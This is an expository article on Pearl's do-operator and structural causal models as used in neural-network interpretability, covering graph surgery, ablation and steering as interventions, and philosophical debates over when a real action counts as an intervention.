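# Pearl's do-operator and undisturbed causal parents in the analysis of neural networks

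## Causal models and the parts of a neural network

The do-operator is a notation from causal inference. It comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rules for reasoning with it date from 1995. Writing do(X = x) means that someone outside a system sets the variable X to the value x, regardless of the value its usual causes would have given it. Asking how this affects another variable Y is different from asking what Y tends to be when X happens to equal x. For example, a low barometer reading predicts a storm, but forcing the needle down does not cause one. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), a paper written for economists, makes the same distinction between P(Y | X = x), which can be estimated by observing X and Y together, and P(Y | do(X = x)), which observation alone may not be enough to determine.

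People who study neural networks took up the notation because they had run into the same gap. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical operations, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights used in them. Interpretability researchers try to find which intermediate results produce a given behaviour. According to Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, researchers could at first read small networks by hand, but once language models had grown far too large for that, many turned to probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of the input, such as a word's grammatical role, from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not whether the network uses it, and researchers did not often check. Around 2017 and 2018 some of them began to change the internal numbers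 directly, for instance by forcing single neurons on or off. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) then put such experiments into Pearl's terms. It gave a language model prompts like "The nurse said that", compared the probabilities of continuations that differed in grammatical gender, and treated individual neurons as mediators, which are variables on the causal path from the prompt to the output.

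Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Position*. Suppose the numbers at one stage of a language model accurately predict whether it will refuse a request. An earlier stage may carry different information that drives both those numbers and the refusal, in which case changing the numbers would not affect the refusals. The claim that a component *controls* refusal is about what would happen if the component changed, so it needs the do-operator or something equivalent. Networks are unusually easy to experiment on in this way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that nobody can measure and manipulate every small part of a brain, an economy or the weather, but anyone with access to a network's weights can do so for the network.

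### Structural causal models

The do-operator acts on a structural causal model. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines such a model by four parts: a set U of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model; a set V of endogenous variables, whose values the model computes; a function for each variable in V, which computes it from other variables, possibly including some in U; and a probability distribution over U. In a single case, where the values in U are given, the functions determine the value of every variable in V. The distribution matters only for statements about a population of cases. In work on networks, a single case is usually one prompt, and the population is a set of prompts.

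A very small network will serve as the running example. It has one input x and three computed variables:

- A := x
- B := 2A
- Y := A + B

With x = 1, this gives A = 1, B = 2 and Y = 3. The sign ":=" marks an assignment, which runs in only one direction. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) stresses this point about structural equations in general. B = 2A and A = B/2 are algebraically equivalent, but as assignments they are different models, because A determines B in the first and B determines A in the second.

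The parents of a variable are the variables that appear directly in its function. But a variable can appear in a function without affecting its result, as A does in "B + 0 × A", so a stricter test helps. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, says that a function depends on a variable W if changing W while holding everything else fixed can change the function's result. The graph that the functions induce has an arrow from W to V wherever V's function depends on W. The ancestors of a variable are its parents, their parents, and so on. Its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows forward.

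| Variable | Function | Parents | Ancestors | Descendants | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | none (exogenous) | none | none | A, B, Y | 1 |
| A | x | x | x | B, Y | 1 |
| B | 2A | A | A, x | Y | 2 |
| Y | A + B | A, B | A, B, x | none | 3 |

In an ordinary run, x and A always have the same value. Keeping them as two variables lets an experimenter overwrite A without changing the input.

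Because the graph has no loops, its variables can be ordered so that parents come before their children. Computing the variables in that order gives each one exactly one value for a given input. Running a network from input to output computes its variables in such an order.

To check whether Y depends on B, Makhija's test holds A fixed and changes B alone, say from A = 1, B = 2 to A = 1, B = 5. The test uses the second pair even though no input ever produces it, since B is always twice A in ordinary runs. In all of those runs, the formulas Y = A + B, Y = 3A and Y = 1.5B are true, so someone who couldn't see the code would have no way to choose between them, however many runs they recorded. Yet the second formula makes A the only parent of Y, the third makes B the only parent, and all three give different values for Y when someone overwrites B alone.

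An arrow, or even a chain of arrows, from one variable to another also does not guarantee that changing the first will change the second. Makhija gives a case with the same shape as the running example, in which every variable is 0 or 1. B copies A, and Y is 1 only if A and B differ. They never differ when B is left to copy A, so Y is 0 whether A is 0 or 1, although A is a parent of Y. The running example would behave the same way if its second line were B := −A, because the two routes from A to Y would cancel and Y would always be 0. So an experimenter who changes one part of a network and sees no change in the output has not shown that the part is disconnected from the output. However, Makhija proves that setting variables that are not ancestors of Y (and are not Y itself) never changes Y.

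### The parts of a language model

Most of the research on this subject concerns transformers, the architecture that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies as the basis of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each place in the sequence is a token position. It converts the token at each position into a vector, a list of numbers, called the embedding. The vectors then go through a series of layers. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes at one place for one input. Activations change from one prompt to the next, while the weights stay the same.

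Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feedforward part. The attention part consists of several parallel attention heads. Each head takes information from the current position and earlier ones and adds its result at the current position, so heads are the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The feedforward part works on each position separately. Later positions are therefore never ancestors of earlier ones, and by Makhija's result, an edit at the tenth token cannot change what the network computed at the fifth.

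The way in which these components combine matters a good deal for causal questions. A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the same thing as an equation. If h(0) is the starting vector at some position, the stream after layer L is

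h(L) = h(0) + (everything that the heads and feedforward parts of layers 1 to L have added).

Both descriptions simplify slightly, because they absorb a rescaling step called layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights.

The small network has this shape: A is the embedding, B is the output of a single layer that takes A as its input, and Y is the stream after the layer has added its output. A affects Y both directly and through B. The direct route contributes 1 to the final value of 3, and the layer contributes 2. Elhage and colleagues use the term "direct path" for the route in a real transformer from the embedding to the output that bypasses every layer. Adding layers creates more routes, because any later component can take as input what any earlier one added. An early change to the stream therefore carries forward both directly and through every later component that responds to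 it. In a real model, B would be a complicated nonlinear function of A, and both would be vectors with a few hundred to tens of thousands of entries.

A feature is a direction or subspace of the activations that someone takes to carry one piece of information. Joshi and colleagues use the word in a purely geometric sense and treat what a feature means, if anything, as a separate empirical question. A concept is the human-level variable that a feature is supposed to represent, such as the name of a person in the prompt. There is no particular reason for features to line up with single entries of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but different numbers in every entry.

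Researchers therefore use tools for finding directions. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a separate model trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions will each correspond to something a person can recognise, but even if they do, other dictionaries may also fit the activations.

### The computational graph and the concept graph

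Treating a network as a structural causal model takes almost no work. In a simple feedforward network, the inputs are the exogenous variables, the activations of the internal neurons are the endogenous variables, and the weights and coded operations supply the functions (Bleher, 2026, *The Tangled Web They Weave*). *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) had already called this reading trivial, and added that a recurrent network must first be unrolled into a sequence of time steps, because its outputs feed back into it and its graph would otherwise contain loops. The resulting causal graph is the network's computational graph, with activations as variables and coded operations as arrows.

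Anyone who has the code and the weights knows this graph completely. The weights are needed because a diagram of the architecture shows only which dependencies are possible, and a weight of exactly zero removes one of them. Researchers in fields such as medicine intervene to discover an unknown graph, but intervening on single neurons would, as Bleher observes, only reproduce the wiring that the architecture already specifies. Geiger and colleagues go further and consider all the causal facts at the level of weights and activation functions already known.

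Mueller and colleagues accept the computational graph as the full causal graph of a network, but note that it is too large and too hard to read to serve as an explanation. People want a smaller graph whose variables mean something. Shrinking the graph is easy, but choosing useful intermediate variables is hard. Chattopadhyay and colleagues shrink it by substituting the internal functions into one another until only inputs and outputs remain. For the small network this leaves Y := 3x, which is correct but omits A and B. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states the limiting case, which is that any network has a valid causal model with a single hidden variable equal to the network's output.

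In an example from Mueller and colleagues, a model refuses a request. It may have refused because something inside it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentioned a demographic group, which often went along with toxicity in the training data. The graph for the first explanation runs from request to toxicity to refusal, and the graph for the second runs from request to mention of a group to refusal. The two graphs predict the same behaviour on many prompts, but they predict different behaviour on a polite question about a minority and on an abusive message that mentions no group. The variables in these graphs are concepts, and no line of the code defines a variable called "toxicity". A researcher has to propose it, say which activations carry it, and then show that the arrows are right.

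The proposed causal model tends to come from a person who already knows how to do the task. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives the example of two-digit addition, for which we can write down a plausible procedure because we have learned it: add the ones, carry if necessary, then add the tens. Nobody has such a procedure for most of what a language model does, and even for addition, the network may not work the way schoolchildren do.

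The choice of variables can also depend on the observer, and no measurement can remove that dependence. Bleher built small networks that sort points in the plane into the four quadrants. If one takes the concepts to be the signs of the two coordinates, a neuron that responds to the first coordinate represents one concept, and a neuron that responds to the sum of the coordinates mixes two. If one rotates the axes, the first neuron mixes two concepts and the second represents one, even though the weights are the same.

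The small network can be redescribed in a similar way, with S = A + B and D = B − A replacing A and B. At x = 1 these are 3 and 1, and from them we can recover A = (S − D)/2 = 1 and B = (S + D)/2 = 2, so the new pair carries the same information as the old one. In the new description, Y equals S and has one parent instead of two. We can tell from the code which description the program follows, because it computes A and B by name and never computes D. When the variables are concepts spread over thousands of activations, there is no such code to check, and most of the difficulties in applying the do-operator to networks arise for this reason. We can easily state what overwriting an activation does in the computational graph, but it is much harder to establish that the edit set one concept without disturbing that concept's own causes.

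## What the do-operator changes and what it leaves alone

The operation do(X = x) replaces the function that computes X with the constant x and changes nothing else in the model. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, describes X as passing from its old mechanism to a new one that simply sets the value, while every other mechanism carries on as before. In the small network, do(B = 6) gives:

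- A := x
- B := 6
- Y := A + B

With x = 1, A is still 1, B is 6 and Y is 7.

Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, give the example of an OR gate, whose output X is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Connecting X to ground forces it to 0 regardless of the inputs. The inputs keep their values, and the rest of the circuit responds to this 0 as it would to any other. The circuit may now be in a state that it could never reach by itself, with an input at 1 and the output at 0. Galles and Pearl's definition allows such states, and they give them as the reason an intervention has to break a mechanism. They also require the change to be the smallest one that makes X = x true for every setting of the exogenous variables. They compare this to a child who is told to clean his face and does not jump into a swimming pool to do it.

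### Deleting the arrows into X

Once B's function is a constant, B depends on nothing, so the arrow from A to B disappears from the graph. The arrows from A to Y and from B to Y remain. In general, this step is called graph surgery, and it deletes every arrow that enters X and keeps all the others, including those that leave X.

Makhija points out that replacing functions and deleting arrows cannot be the same operation, because the graph does not contain the value that the intervention assigns. For example, do(B = 6) and do(B = 100) delete the same arrow. But the final graph is the same whether one replaces the functions and then works out which dependencies remain, or works out the dependencies first and then deletes arrows. To prove this, Makhija checks whether each method leaves an arrow from W to V, for any two variables W and V. If the intervention sets V, then V's function becomes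 a constant, so no arrow can enter V, and surgery also deletes every arrow into V. If the intervention does not set V, then V's function is unchanged, so V keeps its incoming arrows, and surgery also leaves them in place.

This argument applies to graphs that show actual dependencies. A diagram of a network's architecture may also contain unused arrows. Surgery on such a diagram deletes the unused arrows into X but keeps those elsewhere. Makhija shows that surgery on a diagram produces the correct graph for every intervention only if the diagram started with no unused arrows.

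Makhija proves that a set of values is the outcome of an intervention exactly when each variable the experimenter set has its assigned value and every other variable still satisfies its original equation. This gives a simple way to check a claimed result. For do(B = 6) with x = 1, the values A = 1, B = 6, Y = 7 pass, but A = 3, B = 6, Y = 9 fail because A := x would have given 1.

### Observing B = 6 and setting B = 6

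The values that failed this check are correct when someone who cannot see the input reads B = 6 in a run of the unedited network. All three functions are still in place, and B := 2A returns 6 only if A is 3, so the input must be 3 and Y must be 9.

Observing B = 6 is informative about A because B's function ties B to A. The intervention do(B = 6) removes that function. The experimenter now sets B to 6 whatever A is, so the value is not evidence about A. Conditioning on a variable therefore gives information about its parents, while intervening on it does not. In the running example, B is 6 in both cases, so the difference between 9 and 7 comes entirely from the direct route from A to Y.

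Galles and Pearl make the same point about a garden sprinkler, which people tend to run in the dry seasons. Finding the sprinkler on suggests that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Turning it on yourself supports neither conclusion, and affects only whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery.

Observation can also be informative where an intervention would have no effect. In an economic model that Galles and Pearl discuss, demand for a product depends on its price, household income and unmeasured factors, and the price depends in turn on demand. If price had no influence on demand, fixing the price by law would not change expected demand. But someone who observed the price would still revise their estimate of demand, because the unmeasured factors affect demand, which in turn affects the price.

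### The truncated factorisation formula

In a population of cases, the same difference shows up in the probabilities. If no outside factor influences two variables at once, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here vᵢ is a value of the variable Vᵢ, and paᵢ stands for the values of its parents. The truncated factorisation formula says what happens to this product under an intervention:

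P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X

This formula holds for combinations of values in which X equals x. Any other combination has probability 0. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) writes the formula in the same way, putting X at some position in the order of variables and omitting that position from the product.

The missing factor is P(x | the parents of X), the probability that X's old function would have returned x. It drops out because X now equals x whatever values its parents take. The factors for X's parents are unchanged, so the parents keep their distribution. The factors for X's children are also unchanged, except that X always equals x in them.

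Suppose the small network receives the inputs 1, 2 and 3 equally often. A always equals x, so we can leave x out and write the ordinary product as P(a) × P(b | a) × P(y | a, b). The intervention do(B = 6) removes the middle factor. If we condition on B = 6 instead, we keep that factor and divide the product by P(B = 6), which is 1/3.

| A | Probability of A | Probability that B = 6, given A | Y when B = 6 | Probability of this row after observing B = 6 | Probability of this row under do(B = 6) |
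|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1/3 |

The factor in the third column carries information from B back to A. Multiplying by it rules out the first two rows. Without it, A keeps its original distribution, and Y is 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability.

The first two rows combine B = 6 with values of A that never occur with it in an ordinary run, so their values of Y come from the function Y := A + B, not from records of past runs. When Pearl asks what observational data can establish, he avoids this problem by considering only distributions that give every combination of values a nonzero probability. Networks generally do not satisfy this condition. An experimenter can still run the code on a missing combination, but the result may not show how the network normally behaves.

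The condition that outside factors be independent also matters for language models. The words of a prompt are correlated, so treating each token as an independent input would make the formula wrong. Pearl handles a factor that influences several variables by adding it to the graph, which here means treating the whole prompt as one variable. If the network adds no random noise, every probability in the formula except the prompt's own is then 0 or 1, and the formula amounts to running each prompt with the edit in place and weighting each result by how common its prompt is.

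Most of these ideas are older than the notation. Pearl traces the practice of reading each equation as a separate mechanism to econometrics, particularly the work of Ragnar Frisch in 1938, Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and Herbert Simon in 1953. He credits Robert Strotz and Herman Wold with the first explicit proposal, in 1960, to represent an intervention by "wiping out" an equation. The truncated formula can be derived from one James Robins published in 1986. It also follows from the Manipulation Theorem of Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who worked out in their 1993 book what interventions do to graphs. They reported that Fienberg had independently conjectured the formula in a seminar in 1991. Pearl wrote set(X = x) in his 1995 paper, and by 1997 Galles and Pearl were writing do(X = x).

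In that paper, Pearl mainly wanted to know when observational data are enough to calculate the effect of an intervention. His leading example is a study of whether fumigating the soil increases oat yields. The farmers insist on choosing which plots to treat, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. The truncated formula cannot be applied directly because it needs data on the treatment's parents, and that population is one of them. Someone who has a network's weights can usually avoid this problem by carrying out the intervention and recording what happens.

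### Three requirements in one definition

The definition of do(X = x) combines three requirements that are easy to conflate. X's parents must keep their values or, in a population, their distribution. X must stop depending on its parents. Every other function must stay the same, a requirement known as modularity. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) describe modularity as a principle that the usual treatment of interventions assumes.

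In the oats example, an intervention on fumigation would leave last year's eelworms as they were, and the choice of plots would no longer depend on them. The oats would also respond to a given treatment and a given number of worms just as they did when the farmers were choosing. An actual experiment could fail in any one of these respects and succeed in the other two. The small network shows what each failure looks like:

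| Edit | A, B, Y when x = 1 | A, B, Y when x = 2 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B := 6 | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 6, 8 | nothing; this is do(B = 6) |
| B := 6, and the input is changed to 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 3, 6, 9 | the parent A does not keep its value |
| B := 2A + 4 | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 8, 10 | B still responds to A |
| B := 6 and Y := B | 1, 6, 6 | 2, 6, 6 | Y's function has changed |

For x = 1, the first and third edits give the same results. An experimenter who tried only that input could not tell whether B had stopped responding to A, so to check this requirement, the experimenter has to test more than one input or read the edit's code.

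The requirement about parents partly follows from the other conditions. In a graph without loops, X is never an ancestor of its own parents, so setting X cannot change them. If the outside inputs are also unchanged, and the edit does not alter the functions of the parents or their ancestors, the parents must keep their old values. The second edit in the table changes the input, so the parents can change.

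In causal models with loops, intervening on a variable leaves its parents' functions unchanged but can change their values. In Galles and Pearl's economic model, for example, price and quantity are parents of each other, so fixing the price changes the quantity but not the equation that determines it. Feedforward networks and unrolled recurrent networks have no loops, so an intervention in them leaves the parents' values unchanged too.

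In a mathematical model without feedback, do(X = x) meets all three requirements automatically. An action in the world may not meet them, and *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that some natural ways of deciding whether it does are circular.

### Kinds of intervention, including ablation and steering

A hard (or atomic) intervention replaces a function with a constant. A soft intervention replaces it with another function, which may still depend on the variable's parents. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) uses "soft" for the whole family and treats constants as a special case. At the other extreme, it includes the idle intervention, which keeps the original function and so changes nothing. Between the two are conditional interventions, which compute the new value from the parents by a different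 rule, and stochastic interventions, which draw it from a probability distribution.

A stochastic intervention draws X from a new distribution. If that distribution depends on X's parents, X still responds to them. If it doesn't, the intervention cuts X off from its parents just as setting X to a constant would, even though X's value varies from run to run. Jørgensen and colleagues call an intervention perfect if the new distribution does not depend on the parents, so their term covers both constants and this kind of random draw.

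An intervention can also set several variables at once. In the small network, do(A = 4) alone gives B = 8 and Y = 12, but do(A = 4, B = 2) gives Y = 6, because B no longer depends on A. Without any intervention, x = 1 gives B = 2 and Y = 3. Since B is 2 in both cases, the increase in Y from 3 to 6 comes only from the direct route from A to Y. Makhija proves that interventions on different variables can be made in either order, and that if two interventions set the same variable, the later value replaces the earlier one. An experimenter who sets B and then A should therefore make sure the program does not recompute B from the new A.

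The effect of setting two variables together can't in general be inferred from the effects of setting each alone. Galles and Pearl construct a model in which changing X alone changes the probability of Y, and so does changing W alone, but Y is 1 exactly half the time when both are set. In that model, W normally copies a random outside variable, and as long as it does, Y takes the value of X. Setting W stops the copying, so Y no longer follows X.

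These distinctions are enough to classify the most common edits to neural networks. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Both are hard interventions, provided the average is computed in advance and is the same for every prompt. If the average is instead taken over the tokens of the current prompt, it changes with the prompt, and the intervention is no longer hard. Replacing the activation with its value from another, randomly chosen prompt is a stochastic intervention that does not depend on the activation's parents.

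Steering works differently. The researcher chooses a direction v, for instance one thought to correspond to a polite tone, and a strength α, and applies

h := h + αv

where h is an activation vector. The h on the right is the value that the old function returns, so this does not make h its own parent. The new function is the old one plus a fixed amount. It depends on everything that the old one depended on, and steering is therefore a soft intervention, or in Bynum and colleagues' terms a conditional one. No arrow disappears from the graph.

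This comparison of the edits to B uses the small network with inputs 1, 2 and 3. B averages 4 over these inputs, and the steering edit adds 4 to B.

| Edit | New function for B | B for x = 1, 2, 3 | Y for x = 1, 2, 3 | Does B still respond to A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2A | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 6, 9 | yes |
| zero ablation | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | no |
| mean ablation | 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | no |
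| value from a random prompt | 2, 4 or 6 at random | varies | 5, 6, 7 on average | no |
| steering | 2A + 4 | 6, 8, 10 | 7, 10, 13 | yes |

With a random replacement, B keeps the distribution it has in ordinary runs and loses only its connection to A. Steering raises Y by 4 for every input and leaves the differences between inputs unchanged. Moran and Aragam have a general formula for linear models that covers both extremes, in which the edited variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise plus a shift. Setting all the weights to zero cuts the variable off from its parents, while keeping the weights and changing only the shift gives an edit of the same form as steering.

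Whether steering is a hard or a soft intervention depends on which variable we mean. We could add a new variable S to the network, equal to 0 in ordinary runs, and let B := 2A + S. Steering B by 4 is then the hard intervention do(S = 4), but it remains a soft intervention on B because B's value still varies with A. Pearl mentions a similar version of his theory, in which interventions are themselves extra variables and we find their effects by ordinary conditioning.

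Cutting a variable off from its parents can have an effect separate from that of the value it is set to. Galles and Pearl give a case in which X copies a fair coin, and Y is 1 if X matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. With no intervention, X always matches the coin, so Y is always 1. Under either do(X = 1) or do(X = 0), they match only half the time, so the probability that Y = 1 falls from 1 to 1/2. Conditioning could not lower the probability for every value of X, because the overall probability that Y = 1 is an average of its probabilities given each value. If a model gets worse when a researcher ablates a component, later components may need the missing information, or they may depend on agreement between that component and others. Trying a different constant would not distinguish between these explanations.

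### Effectiveness and composition

Galles and Pearl identified two general properties that interventions have in any structural causal model. They write Yₓ(u) for the value that Y takes after do(X = x) when the exogenous variables have the values u. In an equivalent notation, *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) lists the properties as follows, where W is any other variable that the experimenter might set:

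- Effectiveness: Xₓ,w(u) = x. A variable that someone sets to x has the value x. After do(B = 6), B is 6 for every input.
- Composition: if Wₓ(u) = w, then Yₓ,w(u) = Yₓ(u). Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. With x = 1, B is already 2, so do(B = 2) leaves Y at 3.

Composition also applies when another intervention is already in place. Under do(A = 4), B is 8, so adding do(B = 8) leaves Y at 12.

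In *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), Galles and Pearl prove that the two properties are sound and complete for models without feedback. Soundness means that both properties hold in every such model, and completeness means that they imply every other law that holds in all such models and can be stated in the same language. *Team semantics* adds that the result requires each variable to have a finite range. Models with feedback need a third property, reversibility, which rules out multiple solutions. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) notes that reversibility follows from composition in models without feedback.

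Composition also limits how far observation and intervention can differ. In every ordinary run where B is 6 and Y is 9, forcing B to be 6 would change nothing, so Y would still be 9. The probability of Y = 9 under do(B = 6) is therefore at least the probability of observing B = 6 and Y = 9 together. Both are 1/3 when the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. Galles and Pearl derive the general inequality this way, and it holds in any causal model.

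Effectiveness and composition are both easy to test on the code that carries out an edit. To test effectiveness, one can overwrite an activation and read it back. To test composition, one can save an activation during a run, write it back into the same place in a second run on the same prompt, and compare the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, either the computation is not deterministic or the code has changed something besides the target activation.

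## When a real action counts as an intervention

The do-operator changes a model, so to compare the model's prediction with what happened in the world or in a running program, we need a rule for which actions carry out which interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a variable that records whether a patient has had cataract surgery. Surgeons can operate at different times, in different places and with slightly different equipment, and nothing in the model determines which of these actions count as setting the variable.

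### Woodward's conditions

Pearl's definition requires every mechanism except X's own to stay the same. That includes the mechanism, if there is one, by which X affects Y. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use interventions to explain what it means for X to cause Y, because the definition already refers to that relationship. Partly for this reason, the philosopher James Woodward proposed a different definition in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003) and in a paper with Christopher Hitchcock from the same year. He treats the action as a variable, I, and asks whether I is an intervention on X with respect to a particular Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry that Woodward wrote himself, gives four conditions:

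- I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its previous causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is a cause of I.
- I does not change any other causes of Y, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

A drug trial can break the second condition. If the drug has no effect, but patients recover faster because someone gave them a pill, then the experimenter's action affects recovery without going through the drug. Someone who sets a barometer's needle based on the atmospheric pressure breaks the third condition, and the needle's position will still correlate with storms.

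An experimenter could make the same mistake in the small network, where A := x, B := 2A and Y := A + B, by writing 2 into B when the input is 1 and 6 when the input is 3. The value written depends on the input, which also affects Y through A. Y rises from 3 to 9, but B accounts for only 4 of that increase. The steering edit B := 2A + 4 breaks the first condition instead, because A is still a cause of B.

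Woodward also measures effects differently from Pearl. Pearl's P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y, which includes the contribution of Y's other causes. Woodward compares the values of Y under two settings of X in the same circumstances. For example, with x = 1, do(B = 6) gives Y = 7 and do(B = 2) gives Y = 3, so changing B from 2 to 6 has an effect of 4.

Pearl's definition lets us suppose that X has a new value without asking how it got there. Woodward's conditions refer to a process I that changes X, so we have to ask whether a suitable process exists. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but if we moved the moon by moving another massive object, that object might also pull on the sea directly. Woodward thinks the causal claim is still legitimate, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed.

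### Two arrows that fit the same data

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald show what can go wrong when the rule for recognising interventions comes from the model that the experiment is supposed to test. They imagine a researcher, Omar, who has measured two quantities, A and B (unrelated to the A and B of the small network). The two are jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. Omar is sure that nothing unmeasured affects both, but he doesn't know whether A causes B or B causes A.

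The means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so to check whether a model fits Omar's data we only need to compute these numbers.

| | A → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | A := noise with variance 1; B := A + noise with variance 1 | B := noise with variance 2; A := B/2 + noise with variance 1/2 |
| Variance of A | 1 | 2/4 + 1/2 = 1 |
| Variance of B | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
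| Covariance | 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| A after do(B = 5) | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 2.5, variance 1/2 |

Both models fit the data exactly, so more data of the same kind would not help us choose between them. But they predict different results for do(B = 5), so testing that intervention looks like a good way to choose.

Sofia is certain that A causes B. She predicts that after do(B = 5), B will always be 5 and A will keep its original distribution. Her colleague Omar tries an action that leaves B with a variance of 7, and Sofia points out that he has not fixed B at 5. He tries another, after which B is always 5 and A is always 1, and she says he has also intervened on A. After a third action, B is always 5 and A has its original distribution, and Sofia says this is what she predicted.

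The problem with her reasoning comes out in five steps:

1. Sofia claims that *if* someone carries out do(B = 5), *then* A will keep its distribution and B will be 5. This claim is false if B causes A.
2. To test the claim, we have to know which actions satisfy the "if" part.
3. Suppose that any action after which B is always 5 satisfies it. Then the action that also fixed A at 1 refutes the claim. Sofia rejects this reading, because she thinks that action was not an intervention on B alone.
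4. Suppose instead that an action must make B always 5 *and* leave A's distribution unchanged. The "if" part now contains everything that the "then" part predicts. (A constant B is independent of A, so these two facts fix the joint distribution.)
5. On this reading, the claim is true whether A causes B or B causes A. The original claim was false if B causes A, so this can't be what it meant, and no experiment could count against it.

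A colleague who believed that B causes A could protect that belief in the same way. They would accept an action as do(B = 5) only if A then had a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1/2, and they would describe Omar's last attempt as an intervention on both variables.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove more generally that if an action counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention, then every causal model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experimental test. They call this criterion for interventions the circular interpretation. In their view, successful sciences often avoid it because protocols, background knowledge and conventions restrict which actions count, even if nobody has written the restrictions down.

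### Four requirements that force the circle

Sofia's mistake looks like one that a careful researcher could avoid. However, Jørgensen and his coauthors list four requirements that each seem reasonable for a rule connecting actions to interventions:

- **D1.** If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** One action cannot count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
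- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
- **D4.** If an action creates dependencies that the model's graph rules out, it does not count as an intervention.

For any action that changes the distribution of the variables, a rule that meets all four requirements provably gives the same answer as the circular interpretation.

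To prove this, suppose that an action counts as some intervention d. By D4, the result is compatible with the model's graph, so some intervention b in the model reproduces it exactly, if necessary by changing every variable at once. If we add b to the interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, the model must then predict the same result for b and d. Therefore, an action counts as d only if d's prediction matches what happened.

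For example, Omar's second attempt fixed A at 1 and B at 5. Sofia's model predicts these values for do(A = 1, B = 5), so the attempt counts as that intervention under D1. D2 then prevents it from also counting as do(B = 5), so the result does not refute the model.

### Ways out and what they cost

To avoid the circle, a researcher has to give up at least one of the four requirements. One option is to drop D1 and accept only perfect interventions, which make the variables they set independent of their parents. Suppose A causes B, and an action shifts A's mean to 3. B's mean then rises to 3 as well. Someone who believes B → A has to describe the action as an intervention that gave B a mean of 3, because A still varies with B, which rules out a perfect intervention on A. Under B → A, however, that intervention should give A a mean of 1.5, so the observed mean of 3 refutes the model.

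The drawback is that a slightly messy action can refute a correct model. If the same action also added 1 to B, B's mean would be 4, and A → B would fail too. The rule also doesn't help with Omar's original experiment. Once B is constant, A is independent of it, so a defender of B → A can still say that Omar perfectly intervened on both variables.

Dropping D2 allows one action to count as several interventions. The action that fixed A at 1 and B at 5 then counts as do(B = 5), among other things, and refutes Sofia's model. This rule works well if every available action changes only one variable's mechanism, but a single action that changes two can refute a model whose arrows are all correct. In Omar's case, both arrows are refuted, because his last attempt refutes B → A.

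Jørgensen and colleagues also construct a case in which this rule favours the wrong causal direction. They generate two binary variables from a model in which Z₁ affects Z₂, and the two agree 60% of the time. Every available action changes both variables. One of them sets Z₂ to 1 and sets Z₁ to 1 with probability 0.6, which is what do(Z₂ = 1) would do if Z₂ affected Z₁. The other actions are similar. As a result, the model with the arrow reversed passes every test, while the model that generated the data fails.

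A more intuitive rule gives up both D1 and D2 and counts an action as an intervention only if it is the simplest one that sets the variable to the required value. If a study pays people to smoke for a week and they take up exercise to compensate, their action doesn't count, because it isn't the simplest one that involves smoking. This seems right, but the rule requires a measure of simplicity that does not come from the model, and the choice of measure can determine whether the model is valid.

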